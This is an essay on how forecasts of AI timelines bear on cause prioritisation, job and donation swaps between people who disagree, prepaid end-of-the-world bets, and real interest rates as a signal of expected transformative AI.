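Safety work that pays off within a year or two, such as policy work inside AI companies and detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques, is worth most if timelines are short. Slower work is worth more if timelines are long. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), outreach to school and university students does much less good if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027 than if it can't until 2035 or 2045. Supporting candidates for junior political offices also does less good if timelines are short, because the candidates need time to reach more influential offices.

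Much work on nuclear and biological risk protects people each year until AI changes the problem. Suppose a network for detecting new diseases takes four years to build and then does 1 unit of good a year. It does no good if AI changes the problem in three years, 6 units if that happens in ten years, and 26 units if it happens in thirty. Keeping an existing network open would do 3 units even in the three-year case. Some biosecurity work is also urgent on short timelines, because early AI may make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has built better defences.

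Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts that chance at 80%, it would keep only 20%. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines, because it is often several times better than the next best.

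Delaying the movement's growth would leave it smaller if timelines turn out to be long. Forethought puts its past growth at 10% to 25% a year. A community of 1,000 people that grows by 15% a year reaches about 16,000 in 20 years, but only about 8,000 if it starts recruiting five years late. Some people argue that slow work can wait, because somebody can do it later if timelines turn out to be long, whereas work for short timelines has to happen now. This is right about projects that a larger team could finish quickly, but wrong about growth.

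### Whether short timelines make other causes pointless

Some people who expect AI to transform the world soon go further and conclude that there is little point in working on malaria, farm animals or nuclear war for now.

One argument is that superintelligent AI, if it shares human aims, will solve these problems better than people can. But even if it does so in five years, the good done before then still counts, and a malaria net bought today will have protected people and worn out by then. Some problems need more than intelligence. Scientists developed effective HIV treatments long ago, but political decisions in the United States have since undone much of the system for delivering them.

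Factory farming is a harder case because, although AI might design cheap cultured meat, companies would still have to build the plants and customers would have to want the product. One critic thought companies could build the plants within a couple of years, because AI would save much of the trial and error and investors would have plenty of money. Defenders of work on farmed animals conceded the point about plants but still doubted that people would switch. They also noted that AI that serves most people's present preferences might make factory farms cheaper and larger. If so, AI makes it more urgent to change attitudes to animals before the transition.

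A gloomier argument is that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. How much this reduces the value of other work depends on how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should discount benefits that would come after the extinction by about a tenth, and earlier benefits not at all. Nuclear war could also destroy the results of most other work, yet few people think everybody should stop what they are doing to prevent it.

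Others would save their money and wait, because they expect AI to make present plans obsolete. But a field that stops work loses its experts and may have nobody left to respond when the change comes. Uncertainty about the future also undermines many plans for AI safety.

People who favour AI work can accept all these replies and still say that it does more good than the alternatives. A milder version of their view is that AI cuts the value of other causes by a large fraction, such as half. Clatterbuck, who has defended work on other causes, rejects any general discount, because AI might make some problems worse or raise the stakes of decisions that people make now. For example, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons matters more if AI supplies the expertise that attackers lack. She is right that the discount varies by project, but when AI does make a project less valuable,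 even a moderate discount can change the decision. A job that would do 1.5 units of good without AI does 0.75 after a 50% discount, so someone who could do 1 unit in AI safety should now choose that instead.

### Where effort has the most leverage

How much to plan for a timeline depends both on how likely it is and on how much a person could achieve if it turned out to be right, which Forethought calls their "leverage" on that timeline. People often claim that leverage is highest on short timelines, since few others will have had time to work on the problem and the risk that AI takes control from humans is greater. Forethought replies that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and learn what to do.

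It adds a consideration that it thinks people have neglected, which is how good the future would be if AI didn't take over:

Value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in the risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two Forethought researchers estimated the last term for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. They multiplied the chances of avoiding several other disasters, such as a handful of people seizing power:

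| Date of full automation | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but both value the 2035 future 30% to 55% above the 2027 one. The 2027 future does worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the 2045 future because authoritarian countries, especially China, are likely to have more influence. The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the shortest timeline highest.

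By these figures, someone should focus on 2027 if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in 2035. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can, because they can start at once. Funders probably can't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they should focus on 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on worlds with even later timelines, where humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

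Leverage then has to be weighted by probability. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk by 2 percentage points in the 2027 world and by 1 in the 2035 world, and success is worth 1.4 times as much in 2035. Her leverage is 2 in the earlier world and 1.4 in the later one. If she gives 2027 a 30% chance and 2035 a 50% chance, the weighted values are 0.6 and 0.7, so she should plan for 2035. If she gives them 60% and 25%, the values are 1.2 and 0.35, so she should plan for 2027.

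### Alice and Bob in the wrong jobs

Forethought advises allocating people according to their abilities. People choosing for themselves may instead choose based on the future they expect, even if they are better equipped for a different one.

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing jobs. Alice gives short timelines an 80% chance and Bob gives them 20%. Alice would do 4 units of good in AI safety or 10 in biosecurity, and Bob would do 10 in AI safety or 4 in biosecurity. To keep the example simple, AI safety work does good only if timelines are short, and biosecurity work only if they are long.

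Alice expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units from her work in AI safety and 0.2 × 10 = 2 from biosecurity, so she chooses AI safety. Bob makes the same calculation with the causes reversed and chooses biosecurity, so each takes the job they are worse at. Alice expects 3.2 units from her own work and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from Bob's, or 4 in total, and Bob also expects 4. If they swapped jobs, they would produce 10 units whichever timeline turned out to be right, so both would expect 10.

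| Units expected by Alice, then Bob | Bob works in AI safety | Bob works in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Alice works in biosecurity | 10, 10 | 2.8, 11.2 |
| Alice works in AI safety | 11.2, 2.8 | 4, 4 |

If Alice moves to biosecurity and Bob stays there, they produce 14 units that count only if timelines are long. Alice values this at 2.8, less than if neither had moved, while Bob values it at 11.2. Whatever the other does, Alice expects 1.2 more units if she stays in AI safety, and Bob expects 1.2 more if he stays in biosecurity. But both would be better off if both moved, so they face a prisoner's dilemma, like the two donors who each waited for the other to pay.

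By her own estimate, Alice gives up 1.2 units by moving and gains 7.2 if Bob moves, so she should move if doing so raises the chance that Bob moves by more than one in six. Without signing an agreement, they could resign on the same day, or tell their plan to colleagues whose good opinion they both want to keep. An employer or funder who trusted both could also offer each of them the job that suits them better. The swap would still be worthwhile if working for a future they thought unlikely made both of them 30% less productive, since each would value the result at 7 units, compared with 4 if neither moved.

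*Timeline Swapping*, a post on the movement's forum, proposes the same exchange within AI safety. An experienced machine-learning researcher expects "crunch time" in 20 to 30 years, so she spends much of her time building up the community. A newer researcher thinks crunch time has already come, so he might take a job at an AI organisation where he would have the most impact now, even though it would do little for his later career. If each acted on the other's timeline, she would use her experience now and he would have time to gain some. Forethought's reasoning implies that both should have made these choices even without a swap.

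Readers disagreed about what to call the arrangement. One pointed to work on moral trade, an exchange that each party expects to make the world better by their own values or beliefs. Another thought "epistemic trade" was a better name, because the two researchers differ in their forecasts, not their values.

### Why they might simply agree

If Alice and Bob respect each other's judgement, their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is wrong. Ord thinks that when experts keep disagreeing, everyone should spread their forecasts widely. Someone with a narrow forecast, he argues, has to believe that their intellectual equals are very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, although this should happen about half the time. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. If Alice and Bob both took this advice, their forecasts might become too similar for them to gain from a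 trade.

This is a good objection to the beliefs that make the swap necessary, but not to the jobs that result from it. If Alice and Bob agree on a probability, each will make the best choice by their shared estimate. At 50%, she expects to produce 2 units in AI safety and 5 in biosecurity, and he expects the reverse, so they take the same jobs as if they had swapped. At 75%, Alice should join Bob in AI safety, and both value the result at 10.5 units, slightly more than the swap.

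Updating only part of the way can leave them in a worse position. Suppose Alice lowers her estimate to 70% and Bob stays at 20%. Alice now prefers biosecurity, so both work on it and nobody works on AI safety. She values this outcome at 4.2 and would still like Bob to move to AI safety. But Bob values it at 11.2 and would lose by moving, and Alice can't offer to move in return because she already has. She would need another way to persuade him, such as money.

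As beliefs converge, people have less to gain from swapping. For Alice and Bob, the gain disappears all at once when each gives their favoured timeline less than about 71%, because both then choose the job they are better at without any agreement. The gain shrinks gradually for a community with many such pairs. Suppose everyone does 10 units in the job they are better at, and both members of a pair do the same number of units in their other job, with that number equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

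| Chance each member of a pair gives to short timelines | Gain for Alice and Bob | Pairs that gain by swapping | Average gain over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 6 | 89% | 4.0 |
| 80% and 20% | 6 | 75% | 2.8 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 57% | 1.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 33% | 0.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Whether Alice and Bob should meet in the middle depends on their track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, by a small amount. If Bob's 20% is based on the kinds of forecasts that were too low, he should move further than Alice. Still, 18 months of progress on benchmarks and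 products is limited evidence about when AI will transform the world.

Swapping also avoids the double-counting that makes herds overconfident, because Alice can work on biosecurity and still tell people she thinks short timelines are 80% likely.

### When a swap is worth arranging

The example exaggerates how often people need to swap, because most work is useful on more than one timeline. Safety researchers who prepare for 2028, for instance, also train colleagues who will still be working in 2040. Suppose each unit keeps a quarter of its value if the other timeline turns out to be right. Alice then expects 3.4 units from AI safety and 4 from biosecurity, so she chooses biosecurity, which suits her better, without any promise from Bob. With these numbers, she and Bob need a deal only if less than a sixth of the value carries over.

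Before they agree to anything, Alice and Bob should also check that their forecasts conflict. If Alice is thinking of an automated coder and Bob of AI that can do nearly all office work, their probabilities may be compatible, and their choice of jobs should depend on how soon each kind of job has to produce results. Forecasts can also rest on different assumptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to intervene could give a date ten years later and still agree with the group about the technology.

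Beliefs about AI can also change much faster than careers. Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. If Alice started a five-year biology doctorate as her half of a swap and Bob then adopted her view, both would want her back in AI safety as long as their shared probability was above about 71%. Swaps therefore suit jobs that people can leave within a year or two, and the parties should agree to compare forecasts again before either commits to anything longer.

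## Swaps, loans and bets across AI timelines

People who disagree about timelines can swap donations more easily than jobs, because a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduced the general idea with an example. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to the poor. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to the poor and eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and that he will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and both think the world is better for it.

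Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Two charity directors who swap a car for a new website are not making a moral trade, because they differ only in what their charities need. Nor are investors who trade shares because they expect different prices. Two people who share the same values and disagree only about when AI will arrive can still trade, but by this definition it isn't moral trade, although effective altruists often use the term for such trades too.

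Victoria and Paul can disagree for ever and both stay pleased with their deal, but Alice and Bob, who disagree about timelines, will find out who was right. One of them will probably regret the bargain. Alice and Bob might also share evidence, come to agree and lose their reason to trade, whereas no forecast will settle Victoria and Paul's disagreement about how much chickens matter. But people who disagree about the future can each promise to pay in the future they think unlikely, which Victoria and Paul cannot do. They have to make these promises early because, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out, some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out.

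### A gift now for a gift later

Alice thinks AI will probably transform the world within five years and wants money for AI safety now. Bob thinks this is unlikely and prefers global health. Some effective altruists have proposed that someone like Bob give to AI safety today, and that someone like Alice give a larger sum to global health on an agreed date if nothing drastic has happened by then.

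Suppose Bob gives $10,000, and the date is five years away. He thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing drastic will happen and a 90% chance that Alice will then keep her word. He sees no value in the AI safety work and values a dollar to global health equally in either year. Then:

Smallest repayment Bob will accept = $10,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) = about $13,900

That is equivalent to 6.8% annual interest. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that she will have to pay, so she expects the deal to cost her about $2,800. If she values a dollar to global health in five years as much as a dollar to AI safety today, she gains from any repayment below $50,000. With a repayment of $25,000, for example, Bob expects global health to receive $18,000 in exchange for his $10,000, and Alice expects to pay $5,000.

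The gain comes entirely from their different forecasts. If they agreed on the chance that nothing drastic will happen, Alice would expect to pay at least $11,100 for a $10,000 gift, whatever that chance was. She would do better to give her own money, unless she had none to spare or was a much less patient donor than Bob.

Bob's price is sensitive to the assumptions. If he trusted Alice only 50%, he would need $25,000, or 20% a year. He could instead buy five-year inflation-protected American government bonds, which paid 2.58% a year above inflation in November 2026, according to the German investment site aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026). Allowing for that, he needs $15,800 after inflation, or 9.5% a year.

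Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that such a deal requires. Factual trust is confidence that the other person will do what they promised. Counterfactual trust is confidence that they wouldn't have done it anyway, and contracts can't provide it. If AI hasn't changed much in five years, Alice may go back to supporting global health anyway. If Bob thinks there is a 40% chance of that, only 60% of her repayment is a real gain to him, and his minimum rises from $13,900 to $23,100. Ord thinks this problem is smallest when the trade is over within about a year and the parties know each other well, and a five-year swap between strangers meets neither condition.

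### Banks, bets and salaries

Alice could borrow the $10,000 from a bank and give it away. She would never repay the loan if the world ended, but she would still owe the bank if AI changed everything and people and courts survived. She would expect the loan to cost the same as a swap at the same interest rate only if every drastic future ended the world. If she thinks people and courts would survive in half of the drastic futures, she would have to repay in 60% of all futures instead of 20%, and borrowing at 5% above inflation would cost her $7,700 on average. A friend can agree to excuse her from repaying if AI changes everything, which is the main advantage of a swap over a bank loan.

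An end-of-the-world bet also works like a loan. The pessimist could never collect on an ordinary bet, so the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface.

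Doubling money in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan. Financially it doesn't, so Yudkowsky's acceptance is weak evidence of what he believed. Yudkowsky also said that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, and joked that he was trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

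The 2024 bet between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon, was closer to a donation swap. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must send €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo had in mind The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals. He estimated that the deal was worth making if he had at least a 60% chance of getting the full amount, since shares would have earned him about 20% in the meantime. He thought the chance was about 90%.

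Colbourn pays the equivalent of 21% a year, and critics told him to borrow elsewhere. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he mainly wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a similar deal, in which Colbourn receives $250 from Caplan and owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. That comes to more than 19% a year.

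Applying these rates to Alice's $10,000 for five years gives the following, if she has to repay only when nothing drastic has happened:

| Source of the $10,000 | Repayment, after inflation | What Alice expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank charging 5% above inflation | $12,800 | $2,600 |
| Bet at the 2017 Caplan–Yudkowsky rate | $13,100 | $2,600 |
| Bob, if he ignores what bonds pay | $13,900 | $2,800 |
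| Bob, if he could buy bonds instead | $15,800 | $3,200 |
| Bank charging 10% above inflation | $16,100 | $3,200 |
| Bet at the 2024 Grilo–Colbourn rate | $25,700 | $5,100 |

Alice can also pay people to work on what she thinks is urgent. In the earlier example of two people in the wrong jobs, Bob expected to do 1.2 fewer units of good if he moved from biosecurity to AI safety, while Alice expected the move to do 7.2 more. Suppose $10,000 given to biosecurity does 0.5 units of good if timelines are long, and $10,000 given to AI safety does the same if they are short. Bob expects 0.4 units from each $10,000 given to biosecurity, so a $30,000 gift to biosecurity would compensate him. Alice expects that taking this money from AI safety would do 0.9 units less good there, far less than the 7.2 she expects from Bob's move.

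This arrangement doesn't require anyone to keep a promise for five years, since Bob can leave when the payments stop. It works best with people who are already torn between causes, or who would enjoy the work and worry only about the pay. Hiring people with other priorities may cost too much. When a member with short timelines asked on the movement's forum how to bet on them, a researcher said he would sell an hour of his time for $1,000, even for something that did no good. Another, who has worked in machine learning to earn money for animal charities, thought his price for moving to AI safety was probably too high.

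### Interest rates as a forecast

The reasoning behind Alice and Bob's bargain also links interest rates to what everyone else believes. Even if Bob were sure Alice would repay, his 80% estimate would add 4.6% a year to what he asks for a five-year loan. If all savers shared his forecast and thought money would be useless after a drastic change, even the safest borrowers would have to pay that much on top of ordinary interest. With Alice's forecast instead, the extra would be 38% a year.

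Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turn this into a method of forecasting. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should therefore push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In its simplest form, the standard formula is:

Real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + a × growth in consumption

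Here a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1% and a is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%. Chow and his colleagues define a good outcome from transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, which gives a rate of more than 31%. In the original January 2023 version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

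Their evidence for the link includes bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They admit that the observations overlap. Critics add that rates and growth were both higher a few decades ago, so many of the data points may reflect a single long decline in both.

A more basic objection is that an investor who foresees the transformation can't profit from it. If an asset will pay $100 the day after AI makes money worthless, nobody will want it on the last day that money has value, so nobody should pay for it the day before that, and so on back to the present. Interest rates would then rise only if tens of millions of ordinary savers came to expect the transformation and saved less. On this view, rates reflect the expectations of the comfortable middle class more than the judgement of the best-informed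 traders.

The objection is too strong if money keeps some use after AI arrives, as many investors assume. People who expected rapid progress have already made a lot of money from shares in companies such as the AI chipmaker Nvidia. But their trades move share prices far more than the rate on government bonds. Share prices are also hard to interpret, because expected growth can raise or lower them, as Chow and his colleagues show.

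Economists also disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a later model by the same economist in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls almost to zero. Greater uncertainty can also lower rates, since people who don't know what is coming may save more as a precaution.

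Real rates are no longer low. The rate on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds was −0.6% at the end of 2021, according to Richter's *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (2026). By 23 November 2026 it was 3.19%, and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year earlier. That month the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.90%, the highest rate at such an auction since 2002, according to aktiencheck's *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026).

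The past year's rise in the ten-year rate does not show that investors have come to expect short AI timelines. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes it to $40 trillion of government debt, private buyers who are more sensitive to price than central banks, and heavy corporate borrowing, partly to build AI. Even if the rise came entirely from savers who feared that money would become useless, they would have raised their probability of that happening within ten years by only about 10 percentage points. The rate is also still below its record of 4.41%, set in January 2000.

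Rates of 2.5% to 3.2% are good evidence that most savers don't expect to be dead or enormously rich soon, but much weaker evidence that the savers are right. Someone with short timelines can bet that rates will rise without having to trust a partner, but being right about AI makes the bet pay off only if other people change their minds while money is still useful. The bet can also pay off for unrelated reasons. A 30-year bond that the government sold in August 2020 had lost about half its value by July 2026, and anyone who had bet against it would have made a large profit without being right about AI.

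### Why few people trade

Bob's most obvious worry is that Alice won't pay. Ord proposes that each party put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and keeps it if that party breaks the deal. That works for Victoria and Paul, but not for Alice. If she has to lock up $13,900 to get Bob to give $10,000 to AI safety, she would do more good, by her own values, by giving the $13,900 to AI safety herself. She gains only by promising money she can't give yet, such as future salary, and such promises are the hardest to secure. Colbourn offered to stake his house on bets of up to $250,000, but he heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

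Alice may also have little reason to keep her word when the time comes. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage her reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to pay. If AI arrives later than Alice expected, she may still think AI safety is the best use of her money in 2031. Bob's security therefore rests mostly on her public reputation, which she has less reason to protect if she expects the world to end soon.

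Instalments would help Bob. If the risks of upheaval and default are spread evenly over the five years, he would accept $2,430 a year for as long as nothing drastic happens, or $12,100 in total instead of $13,900. He would also find out within a year if Alice had stopped paying. But she is much more likely to be around to make the early payments, so she would expect to pay $5,100 instead of $2,800.

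Repayment may also come when money is no longer useful. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) started a discussion of this among effective altruists. One reader thought that capital would probably be useless after advanced AI, because people would be extinct, powerless or living in a world unlike this one. Maresca replied that AI might instead make wages collapse and leave billions of people in need. The survivors would then need Alice's repayment more than ever.

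The terms should therefore cover the middle cases. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that nothing drastic happens, a 30% chance of an upheaval in which money still helps people, and a 10% chance that money becomes useless. If Alice owes money only when nothing drastic happens, Bob needs $18,500. If she also owes it after an upheaval, he needs $12,300. If the deal says only "drastic", they could later disagree about whether the upheaval counts, and about a third of the price depends on the answer.

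*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how much detail it takes to avoid this. In August 2026 MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the sceptics Benjamin Moll, an economist, and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person has risen at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The terms exclude a rebound from a recession, count only humans as people, name the official statistics to use and leave disputes to an arbiter. By contrast, Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on dramatic economic change by 2044 in which Caplan himself judges whether he has lost.

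Even when a bet's terms are precise, the bettors still have to consider what the money will be worth. At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side of the bet, that explosive growth will happen, suits anyone who puts the chance above 20%. If a dollar will do half as much good after explosive growth, that threshold rises to 33%.

Risk aversion rules out trades between people who disagree only moderately. Suppose that losing $1,000 hurts Alice and Bob twice as much as gaining $1,000 helps them. If Alice gives short timelines an 80% chance and Bob gives them 20%, they can still find odds that suit both, but at 60% and 40% they can't. If they are equally confident, each must be more than two-thirds sure of their own forecast for a bet to work. If one is surer, the other can be less sure, so Alice at 90% for short timelines could still bet with Bob at 60% for long ones. Risk aversion matters less for donors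 who bet part of their giving, since losing it doesn't make them poorer.

Partners for the pessimistic side of these bets are also scarce. Several members of the movement offered to take Grilo's side of his bet with Colbourn, one of them for up to six figures, and others were willing to do the same for animal charities. Hardly anyone wanted to take Colbourn's side. Caplan writes that between 2017 and 2026 nobody else tried to make Yudkowsky's bet with him, and that he has never met a pessimist about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. He takes this as a sign that pessimists don't really believe their forecasts. But someone who gives extinction a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of having to repay, and people who think they can prevent a disaster may prefer working on that to enjoying themselves.

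Strangers have sometimes traded through websites, but no comparable market exists for AI timelines. Ord describes sites that let thousands of Americans offer to swap votes with someone in another state in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Each pair had to trust each other only until both had voted, not for five years. Repledge, a 2012 site that would have let opposing political donors cancel out their gifts and send the money to charity, shut down before anyone traded, apparently because of the rules on campaign donations.

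The known trades are tiny compared with the roughly $2 billion the movement gives each year, though private deals may be more common than public ones. Grilo's €10,000 is the only gift described here that moved money to AI work in return for a later gift to another cause. None of the prepaid bets has reached its settlement date. The earliest is Grilo's bet with Colbourn, which falls due at the end of 2027, so it is not yet known whether Colbourn will pay.
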